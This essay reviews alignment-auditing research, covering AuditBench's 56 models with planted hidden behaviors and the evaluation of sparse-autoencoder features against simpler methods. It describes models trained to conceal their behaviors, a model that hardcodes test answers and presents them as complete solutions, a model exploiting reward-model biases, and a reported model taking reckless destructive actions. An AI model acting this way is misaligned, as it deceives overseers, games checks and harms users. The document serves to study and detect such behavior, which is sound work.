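In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behavior into a language model, and investigators who don't know the behavior try to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often investigators find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden reward-hacking objective in a 2025 game. Human teams can play only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025) therefore gave the same task to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. A single agent succeeded in 13 percent of runs. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, and pooling many agents' findings raised the success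 rate to 42 percent.

### How AuditBench works

One model is too few to compare tools reliably, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in many ordinary conversations, while others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. Another, when given a programming problem that can't be solved, writes code that contains the expected test answers and presents it as a complete solution.

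The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 made-up documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. Many of these models readily admitted the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it. Half learned to imitate answers with the admissions removed. The other half were trained with KTO, a method that also learns from bad examples, in this case the original admissions. The KTO models admitted the behavior less often than the other half.

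The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and a language model counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behavior. Each tool was tested in 896 runs, 16 for each target model.

Allowing ten guesses makes the task easier than a real audit, where someone has to decide which suspicions to act on. But the scoring is strict in one way, because an agent gets no credit for finding a real flaw that nobody planted.

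### How the feature tool selects its output

The sparse autoencoder tool uses a public dictionary of labeled features made for the original Llama model. It runs the target model on 50 general questions that an investigator might ask, and records the 50 most active features at each token in layer 50. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removes features that concern syntax or other low-level properties, and rates from 0 to 1 how well the remaining features at each token fit a common theme. The tool discards tokens rated below 0.4. It would probably keep a token with features for "legislation", "government oversight" and "criticism of regulators", but discard one with features for "legislation", "baking" and "surnames".

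This selection has two weaknesses. It ranks features only by strength, so a feature that is just as strong in the original Llama model can take up space in the list. Ranking by the change from the original model, as Wang and colleagues did for emergent misalignment, would avoid this. The agent also can't choose the questions. If it suspects the target model behaves oddly with certain users, it can chat with the model to test this, but it can't see which features are active in that conversation.

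### Success rates with each tool

The most successful tools were black-box, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target model's answer. With user sampling, the target model writes the user's next message. With text completion, it continues plain text outside any chat. In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once.

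| Tool available in addition to chat | Runs that found the planted behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoder features provided little benefit on any type of target model. White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, helped on some targets. On models trained on documents and then taught by imitation to conceal, the five white-box tools succeeded 46.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. On KTO models, they did worse than chat alone by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average.

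The way researchers planted a behavior mattered at least as much as the tool. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0 percent, which implies a rate of about 31 percent on models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents describing its own behavior may write another one when asked to continue a text. On models that combined conversation training with KTO, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

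A policy that learns a behavior because it earns reward would not normally have been trained on such documents, so the high scores for text completion are a poor guide to how well the tool would work on such a policy.

### Opposition to AI regulation

Features helped most clearly with a document-trained model that was skeptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the feature tool. The tool listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it found through follow-up questions that the model's skepticism was specific to AI rules.

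The agent did even better on the same model with other tools. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion.

The feature result is also not a fully independent test, because this model was one of the 12 target models that Sheshadri and colleagues used to choose settings such as the 0.4 threshold. They presented the case as an example of a tool making a difference, so it is likely among the best results for features.

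None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favored Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling revealed the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, because the target model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The 50 general questions didn't mention that situation, so they probably did little to activate features related to it.

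### The model that hardcoded test answers

For the model that hardcodes test answers, the features the tool listed included a directly relevant one, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and failed to identify the behavior.

The label identifies a subject but not what the model does with it. A model that writes insecure code, refuses difficult problems or exaggerates its programming skills could activate the same feature. To find the planted behavior, the agent had to think of giving the model an impossible problem and its tests, then read the resulting code. Someone who already knows the planted behavior can easily connect it to the label, so a feature list looks more informative to them than it is to an investigator.

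Sheshadri and colleagues measured this difference while developing their tools. In one quick test, a language model that knew the planted behavior judged whether each piece of a tool's output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well in such tests did not always help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The same gap appeared with black-box tools. Petri's summaries of a model that grows more cheerful during a conversation directly described the rising enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

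Agents also made poor use of good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. When they used prefilling, they often supplied words that the target model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped by doing this work for them.

Poor evidence could also draw agents away from better methods. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of those agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering toward honesty made target models admit to faults they didn't have. On document-trained models with the easier form of concealment, these two tools lowered success by 5 and 11 points.

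A more capable investigator might draw the right conclusion from the programming features, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Their results therefore measure how useful this feature tool was to a small model. A better tool could also improve the results.

### Traces of narrow training

Planted behaviors can be unusually easy to find from a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that they or other researchers had trained on narrow subjects. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and, for each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference between the two models' activations across the texts.

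These differences revealed the training subject, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained to favor cats, converting the difference into words produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the difference to a model's activations while it answered ordinary questions made it produce text similar to its training data.

An agent that had this information and could ask up to five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. The best agent without the information could ask 50 questions and identified the subject for 39 percent.

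Minder and colleagues suggest that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the effect, although some models then learned the planted facts less well. With equal amounts of planted and unrelated text, no agent's average grade exceeded the grade for naming the general topic. Broad training for chat left little or no trace.

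This may help explain why white-box tools did better on AuditBench's document-trained models, since all 40,000 documents concerned PRISM-4, while the conversation-trained models were trained on equal numbers of demonstrations and ordinary conversations. This also makes the weak results for features more discouraging, because behaviors that arise in broad training could leave fainter traces. But the AuditBench tool doesn't compare the target model with the original, so it may have missed traces that a comparison would reveal.

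Planting a behavior can also have unintended effects. In an early version of AuditBench, the KTO models often continued their answers with invented replies from the user. This happened because 11.2 percent of the training examples mistakenly contained a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

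### Secrets with few possible answers

Features were more useful when investigators knew what kind of secret to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of models. One gives hints about a secret word, another follows instructions hidden in encoded text, and the third answers as if it knows the user's gender. All three deny having this knowledge when asked.

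To select features, Cywiński and colleagues used the formula

score = average strength on the chosen tokens × log(1 / density),

where the density is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the feature is active. A feature with strength 4 that is active on half of all tokens scores 4 × 0.69 = 2.8. A feature with strength 1 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 6.9. The formula therefore favors unusual features, whereas ranking by strength alone, as AuditBench does, would put the common one first.

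A small language model then read the feature labels, or the words closest to the features' directions, and guessed the secret. On ordinary prompts, this information raised its success rate in most cases. Features from the original model, before it was trained on the secret, generally didn't help, so the useful information came from that training.

The task was much narrower than AuditBench's. For the gender secret, the auditor only had to choose between two answers, so a single feature related to women could be enough to identify the right one. In AuditBench, the possible answers range from flattery to political loyalty, so the auditor has no comparable shortcut.

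Prefilling still worked better than features. When prompts asked directly for the secret, starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" let the auditor identify the encoded instructions and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time. Features were weaker partly because a model doesn't need to use the secret to refuse a question, so its activations may not contain it when it refuses. The secret word was hard to obtain with any method.

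Cywiński and colleagues trained these models on ten unrelated examples for every one that taught the secret word or the user's gender. In an earlier draft, they had not added the unrelated examples, and white-box methods were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word.

### A model trained to please reward models

Most of these target models learned their behavior by imitation or from documents. The model from the 2025 game also went through reinforcement learning, and its hidden objective concerns reward models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) audited a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

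This model was first trained on made-up documents about an Oxford study, which supposedly found that reward models share 52 strange preferences, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training, including reinforcement learning, taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an agent had to discover the individual habits and also establish that the model had learned that they exploit errors in reward models.

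Sparse autoencoder features did not reliably raise the agents' success rate, whether or not the agents had access to the training data. In their reports, the agents cited features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward model bias. A list of such features can correctly describe several things the policy does for reward without identifying the objective that connects them.

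An agent's success seems to depend on the text used to train the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in the earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on the target model's own training data but failed with one trained on text without the made-up documents. The newer dictionary was also trained only on general text. A dictionary may lack a feature for an idea that is rare in its training text, even if the idea is central to the model's behavior. When the dictionary does contain the feature, it may help partly by letting an agent search for suspicious training documents.

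Agents did better with a natural language autoencoder, the method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were introducing, and could identify the objective without access to the training data. The method uses one language model to describe an activation vector in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Both models began as copies of the audited model, so they already contained some information about the made-up study, which the sparse autoencoder had to learn from activations.

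### Behaviors that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether features help explain behaviors that arise without deliberate training in *Would this change your answer?*. Their program collected unexpected responses to real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find what caused those responses. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the program renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

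The researchers turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behavior. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15 points. In some runs, Claude could also make five requests for features. Each request returned the labels of the 15 most active features at up to 32 tokens.

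The labels did not improve the investigator's predictions, and neither did activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. The result was the same for two target models and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, so a more capable investigator did not make the tools useful on this task.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier audits to where the evidence appears. A planted behavior often activates a concept that is absent from the conversation, such as a secret word, and that concept stands out. In the randomNum example, the cause is already in the prompt. A feature for "minimum and maximum" would probably be active whether or not the parameter names caused the error, so its label would add little to what Claude could read in the prompt.

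The tools in this study could only read activations. The researchers excluded ablation and steering because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result Claude had to predict. The negative result therefore applies to reading feature labels, not to the ablation tests that researchers have used on reward models and policies.

### Features in developers' system cards

Developers also use features to examine models before release, when they don't know in advance what hidden behaviors, if any, a model has. The published results appear in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic describes sparse autoencoder features as one of several interpretability methods it tried as practical tools for investigating the model's behavior.

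Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It trained a dictionary on a version of the model from its later training. *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary of the card, describes a dictionary for activations about two thirds of the way through the network. Researchers used gradients to find the features that mattered most to an output. The feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

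According to *Section 4b* of the same summary, Anthropic also used features related to reward hacking, deception and awareness of being tested to flag transcripts sampled from the model's later training. This is close to describing what a policy is learning, because it applies features to a commercial model during training. But because the features were chosen in advance, they can miss an unexpected objective.

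Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, point out that statements about what a model knew or believed often imply causal claims. For example, saying that a model considered an action legitimate is reassuring only if it would otherwise have refused. They consider activation readings only suggestive evidence for these causal claims, and recommend testing the claims by changing the prompt or the activations where possible. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with an investigator who reads only the transcript, so it is usually unclear how much the features added.

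## Whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods

Several studies have compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. Most used ordinary language models, so what they imply for reward models depends on whether a researcher is using features to measure a known trait or to find an unknown one.

### Detecting a concept that already has a name

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features make better inputs to probes than raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, and recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the feature probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They trained the ordinary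 probes on the raw activations with five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

Reporting the best test result from many probes favors whichever approach has more variants. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the probe that did best on validation data for each task, as a practitioner would, and then measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this with and without feature probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose a feature probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC was slightly lower than without feature probes.

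Feature probes brought no meaningful average improvement when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent, or flipped up to half of the labels. Features might have been expected to help more with such poor data, because a few meaningful inputs leave less room for overfitting.

In eight further tests where the kind of text changed between training and testing, feature probes often generalized worse than logistic regression. A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" separated English texts almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). The feature isn't active on the French phrase, which the label doesn't indicate, so its AUC fell to 0.64 when the texts were translated into French.

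In 2024, Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for feature probes that used every token of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used every token, the share of datasets on which feature probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. They then gave the ordinary probes a learned way to combine tokens, and the share fell to 8.7 percent, which means more than half of the wins had come from a weak baseline.

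These results weaken the case for using features to measure a known trait, such as how often a reward model favors flattery. A researcher who has labelled examples of flattery can expect to do at least as well with an ordinary probe. But the study didn't test whether features affect a model's output, so it isn't evidence against the ablation results on reward models.

Kantamneni and colleagues list Riggs and Brinkmann's study of reward models among the few cases in which sparse autoencoders helped with a real task, and describe it as an application where they "seem to be state of the art". They also caution that each of these positive studies examined a single example, with baselines of varying rigor. Riggs and Brinkmann had no baseline, as a reader objected at the time, so sparse autoencoders may seem state of the art here only because nobody had tried anything else.

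Features also exposed flaws in the datasets, a task closer to finding what a reward model has learned by accident. One feature, active mostly on punctuation, distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. Logistic regression would have revealed the same flaw, since it also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on ordinary text.

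In a standard set of sentences marked as grammatical or not, both methods identified wrong labels. But on the mislabelled sentences, a single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, possibly because one feature has little capacity to fit wrong labels. This could help with cleaning preference data. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that features may also be useful because they divide the difference between two classes into parts, whereas an ordinary probe finds one direction for all of it. A reward model with several superficial preferences might be easier to understand if those preferences were separated.

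### Labels and steering in AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering, which means trying to make a model's responses include a chosen concept. They used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the feature labels of a public dictionary and had GPT-4o mini write texts containing each concept. In the steering test, a language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero.

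| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Features scored poorly at detection mostly because of their labels. Each concept was the label of some feature, so that feature should have detected it well if the label was accurate. Using labelled examples to choose the feature instead closed about nine tenths of the gap to the best method. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas. Counting words also worked about as well as the best single feature, so the texts were easy to tell apart.

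AxBench therefore weakens any description of a reward model that relies on untested feature labels. It matters less when researchers test a label by writing new responses and scoring them, as Riggs and Brinkmann did.

The steering scores are a reason to doubt that a developer can precisely control a policy through one feature. They are weaker evidence about reward models, which don't write text and so can't become incoherent when someone changes a feature. Still, the features chosen with labelled examples detected concepts far better than the others and steered slightly worse, so a feature that accurately tracks flattery in responses may not be the one that changes the reward.

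In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute the steering result. They matched features to topics using the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts, and kept the best 50 matches. On several of the site's forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Leaving out a filter for features that directly affect the output made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement probably came from better matching.

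This shows that the dictionaries contain some features that steer much better than AxBench suggested. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so the result is little evidence of how well a typical feature steers. Their method also needs texts that people have already tagged, so it loses the main advantage of a sparse autoencoder, which is that nobody has to name the concepts first.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

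A dictionary can score well on standard tests without finding the concepts that a network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first showed this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

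A reward model's quirks can be rare, like the reward for unusual tokens that Lambert describes. This experiment suggests that a dictionary could easily miss such a quirk and still reconstruct activations well.

Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B's activations with some of the dictionaries' parts kept at or near random values. The best-scoring version started each feature's direction at random and kept its cosine similarity to that starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

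| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a feature's activity from its label | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A direction kept "near random" can still move well toward a true concept. Suppose r is a feature's random starting direction and f is a true concept at right angles to it, both of length one. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f obeys the rule and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept, compared with a typical value of about 0.02 for two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space. The encoder was also free to learn. Since it determines when each feature is active, and labels describe exactly that, it isn't surprising that the labels remained accurate. With the encoder's directions frozen at random values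 instead, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7 on the label test.

The result poses the biggest problem for reward alignment, which depends on the feature's direction. In the example, the alignment is 0.8(w·r) + 0.6(w·f), so a feature could have an accurate label and an alignment that comes largely from its random starting point. Different training runs can produce different dictionaries, so a researcher could check whether features with the same label have similar alignments across runs. Comparisons of feature strength between chosen and rejected responses don't have this problem, because they don't use the direction. Ablation measures a real effect on the score, but the vector it removes may contain more than the label describes.

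Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and not as a verdict on the method.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, a widely used collection for comparing sparse autoencoders, and found that two failed badly. The first measures how much of the bias in a deliberately biased classifier, such as one that associates a profession with gender, disappears after ablating the features most associated with that bias. The second measures whether ablating the features for one concept harms the classifier for that concept more than it harms classifiers for related concepts. With 500 features ablated, both scores got worse as the autoencoders received more training. With 50 ablated, the second test's scores for the same autoencoder had a standard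 deviation of 23 percent of their average.

The bias test resembles suppressing features to make a reward model less biased. A good score on it is therefore a poor reason to choose a dictionary for that purpose. This criticism doesn't apply to *SteerRM*, which measured the accuracy of the reward models themselves.

The most reliable test was based on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, but even that test did not separate similar autoencoders well. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measure only reconstruction.

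Chanin estimates that two single runs of the one-feature detection test must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 in their random-baseline comparison, though they averaged three runs, which lowers the threshold. A small gap could mean that partly random dictionaries are nearly as good as fully trained ones, or that the tests are too coarse to show how much worse they are.

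### Describing how two models differ

Researchers can find out what training changed in a policy by comparing its responses with those of the original model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this, using pairs of models and 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, and a program groups similar differences and summarizes each group. In the feature-based method, a separate "reader" model processes all the responses, and the features whose frequency differs most between the two models' responses become hypotheses. A language model then checked every hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

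The two methods produced hypotheses that applied about equally often, were about equally reliable for identifying the right model, and were rated about equally interesting. The simpler method usually gave broader descriptions. For example, both methods found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. The simpler method described tables that organize information, while the feature-based one described the pipe and hyphen characters that form tables in Markdown.

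Kempf and colleagues also tested two models with planted behaviors. Both methods revealed that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but only the simpler method detected that its average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Neither method revealed a Gemma model's assumption that its user was a woman, because the prompts rarely elicited it. Features from such a model's own activations did help Cywiński and colleagues' auditor, which had information about what kind of secret to look for.

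The study weakens the claim that researchers need a sparse autoencoder to find changes visible in a policy's responses. It doesn't test features from the policy's own activations, because it used the dictionary only to describe finished text. It also can't show how many differences each method missed, apart from the two planted behaviors.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, got a better result for features with a similar method. On average, their features revealed larger differences between models than language-model baselines, which used two to eight times as many tokens. Much of the difference in token use arises because the reader model only has to process a set of responses once before researchers can compare it with any other set, whereas the baselines have to read the responses again for each comparison.

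### Finding concepts nobody thought to test

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the best defense of sparse autoencoders while accepting most of these negative results. They point out that the probing and steering studies begin with a concept that someone has already named. Simpler methods have advantages there because probes can use all the information in the activations and language models have learned to follow prompts. But someone must think of a concept before training a probe for it or writing a prompt about it, whereas a sparse autoencoder's dictionary supplies candidate concepts.

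Errors also do less harm when a feature is used only as a source of ideas. Suppose a feature labelled "flattery" is active on only half of all flattering responses. It would miss half the cases as a detector, but it can still make a researcher think of flattery. The researcher can then have a language model mark flattery in every response, or add flattery to some responses and see whether their scores rise. Neither test uses the feature, so an inaccurate label may waste some effort but shouldn't lead to a false conclusion. The feature can therefore be useful for suggesting ideas even if a probe detects flattery better.

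One of the successes Peng and colleagues cite is the preference-data study by Movva and colleagues, which found that LMArena users preferred unsafe responses. The two papers share an author.

In another example, Jiang and colleagues hid 10 texts with an odd combination of traits, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They then looked for pairs of features that often occurred together but had unrelated labels. These pairs included the planted combinations. A language model that read the whole collection found the combinations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. The comparison somewhat favors features, because the language model could name at most 10 combinations, while a person would have to search a longer list of feature pairs without knowing which ones were planted.

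Later tests can remove bad suggestions but can't add missing ones, and results on artificial data from Korznikov and colleagues suggest that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. The study by Kempf and colleagues shows that language models can also propose concepts nobody had in mind. Sparse autoencoders therefore have to do better than a reader who looks for patterns in the same responses, which is a higher standard than beating a list prepared in advance.

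Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important. Many familiar problems in reward models have names, such as length bias and flattery. Fein and colleagues measured several of these problems and discovered some new ones without using a sparse autoencoder.

Suggestions also have to help the people who receive them. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used both features and language-model summaries to study how policies changed while learning the strategy game Diplomacy. In two user studies, most of the language model's hypotheses were unhelpful, and even features that people found interesting could be worse than useless, but some feature-based hypotheses did help with prediction. As a further check on their analysis, the researchers added to an untrained agent's instructions,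 and its score rose by 14.2 percent.

### What a fair test on reward models needs

A fair comparison would give two investigators the same reward model and the same scored responses. Each prompt would need several responses, because scores are only comparable within a prompt. One investigator would see labelled features and how much each contributes to the score differences between responses. The other, a person or a language model, would only read high-scoring and low-scoring responses. Both would have the same budget, with training the sparse autoencoder counted against the first investigator's, and both would list the same number of traits they believe affect the score.

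Someone else would then add each trait to some responses and remove it from others, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with their five traits, and measure whether the score moves as predicted. Ablating features would be the wrong way to check the lists, because many of the reader's suggestions might not match any feature.

This would count the true causes that each investigator found, but not those that both missed. To count those too, the researchers would have to plant some causes when they train the reward model, for example by reversing the labels of pairs in which only one response has a certain trait. Some of the planted traits should be rare, and some should be hard to notice when reading. The overlap between the investigators' findings would also matter. If there were ten causes and each investigator found six, with three in common, they would have found nine together, so using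 both methods would be worthwhile even though neither had won. A third investigator with a partly random dictionary, like those of Korznikov and colleagues, would show whether fully training the features had helped.

No published study appears to have run this test on a reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives the kind of list of traits that sparse autoencoder features would have to improve on. Its method used 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B to derive six traits that a policy might exploit, including needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and expressing uncertainty in numbers. Fine-tuning three reward models on data based on these traits made them less susceptible to superficial cues.

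No existing comparison fully tests whether sparse autoencoder features beat simpler methods at describing what a reward model optimizes. Movva and colleagues compared features with principles written by a language model, but checked both against human choices rather than a reward model's scores. *SteerRM* compared features with raw activations, but for reducing a bias the researchers had already identified rather than finding one. AuditBench used planted behaviors and found that the best black-box tools beat features, but it tested policies rather than reward models.
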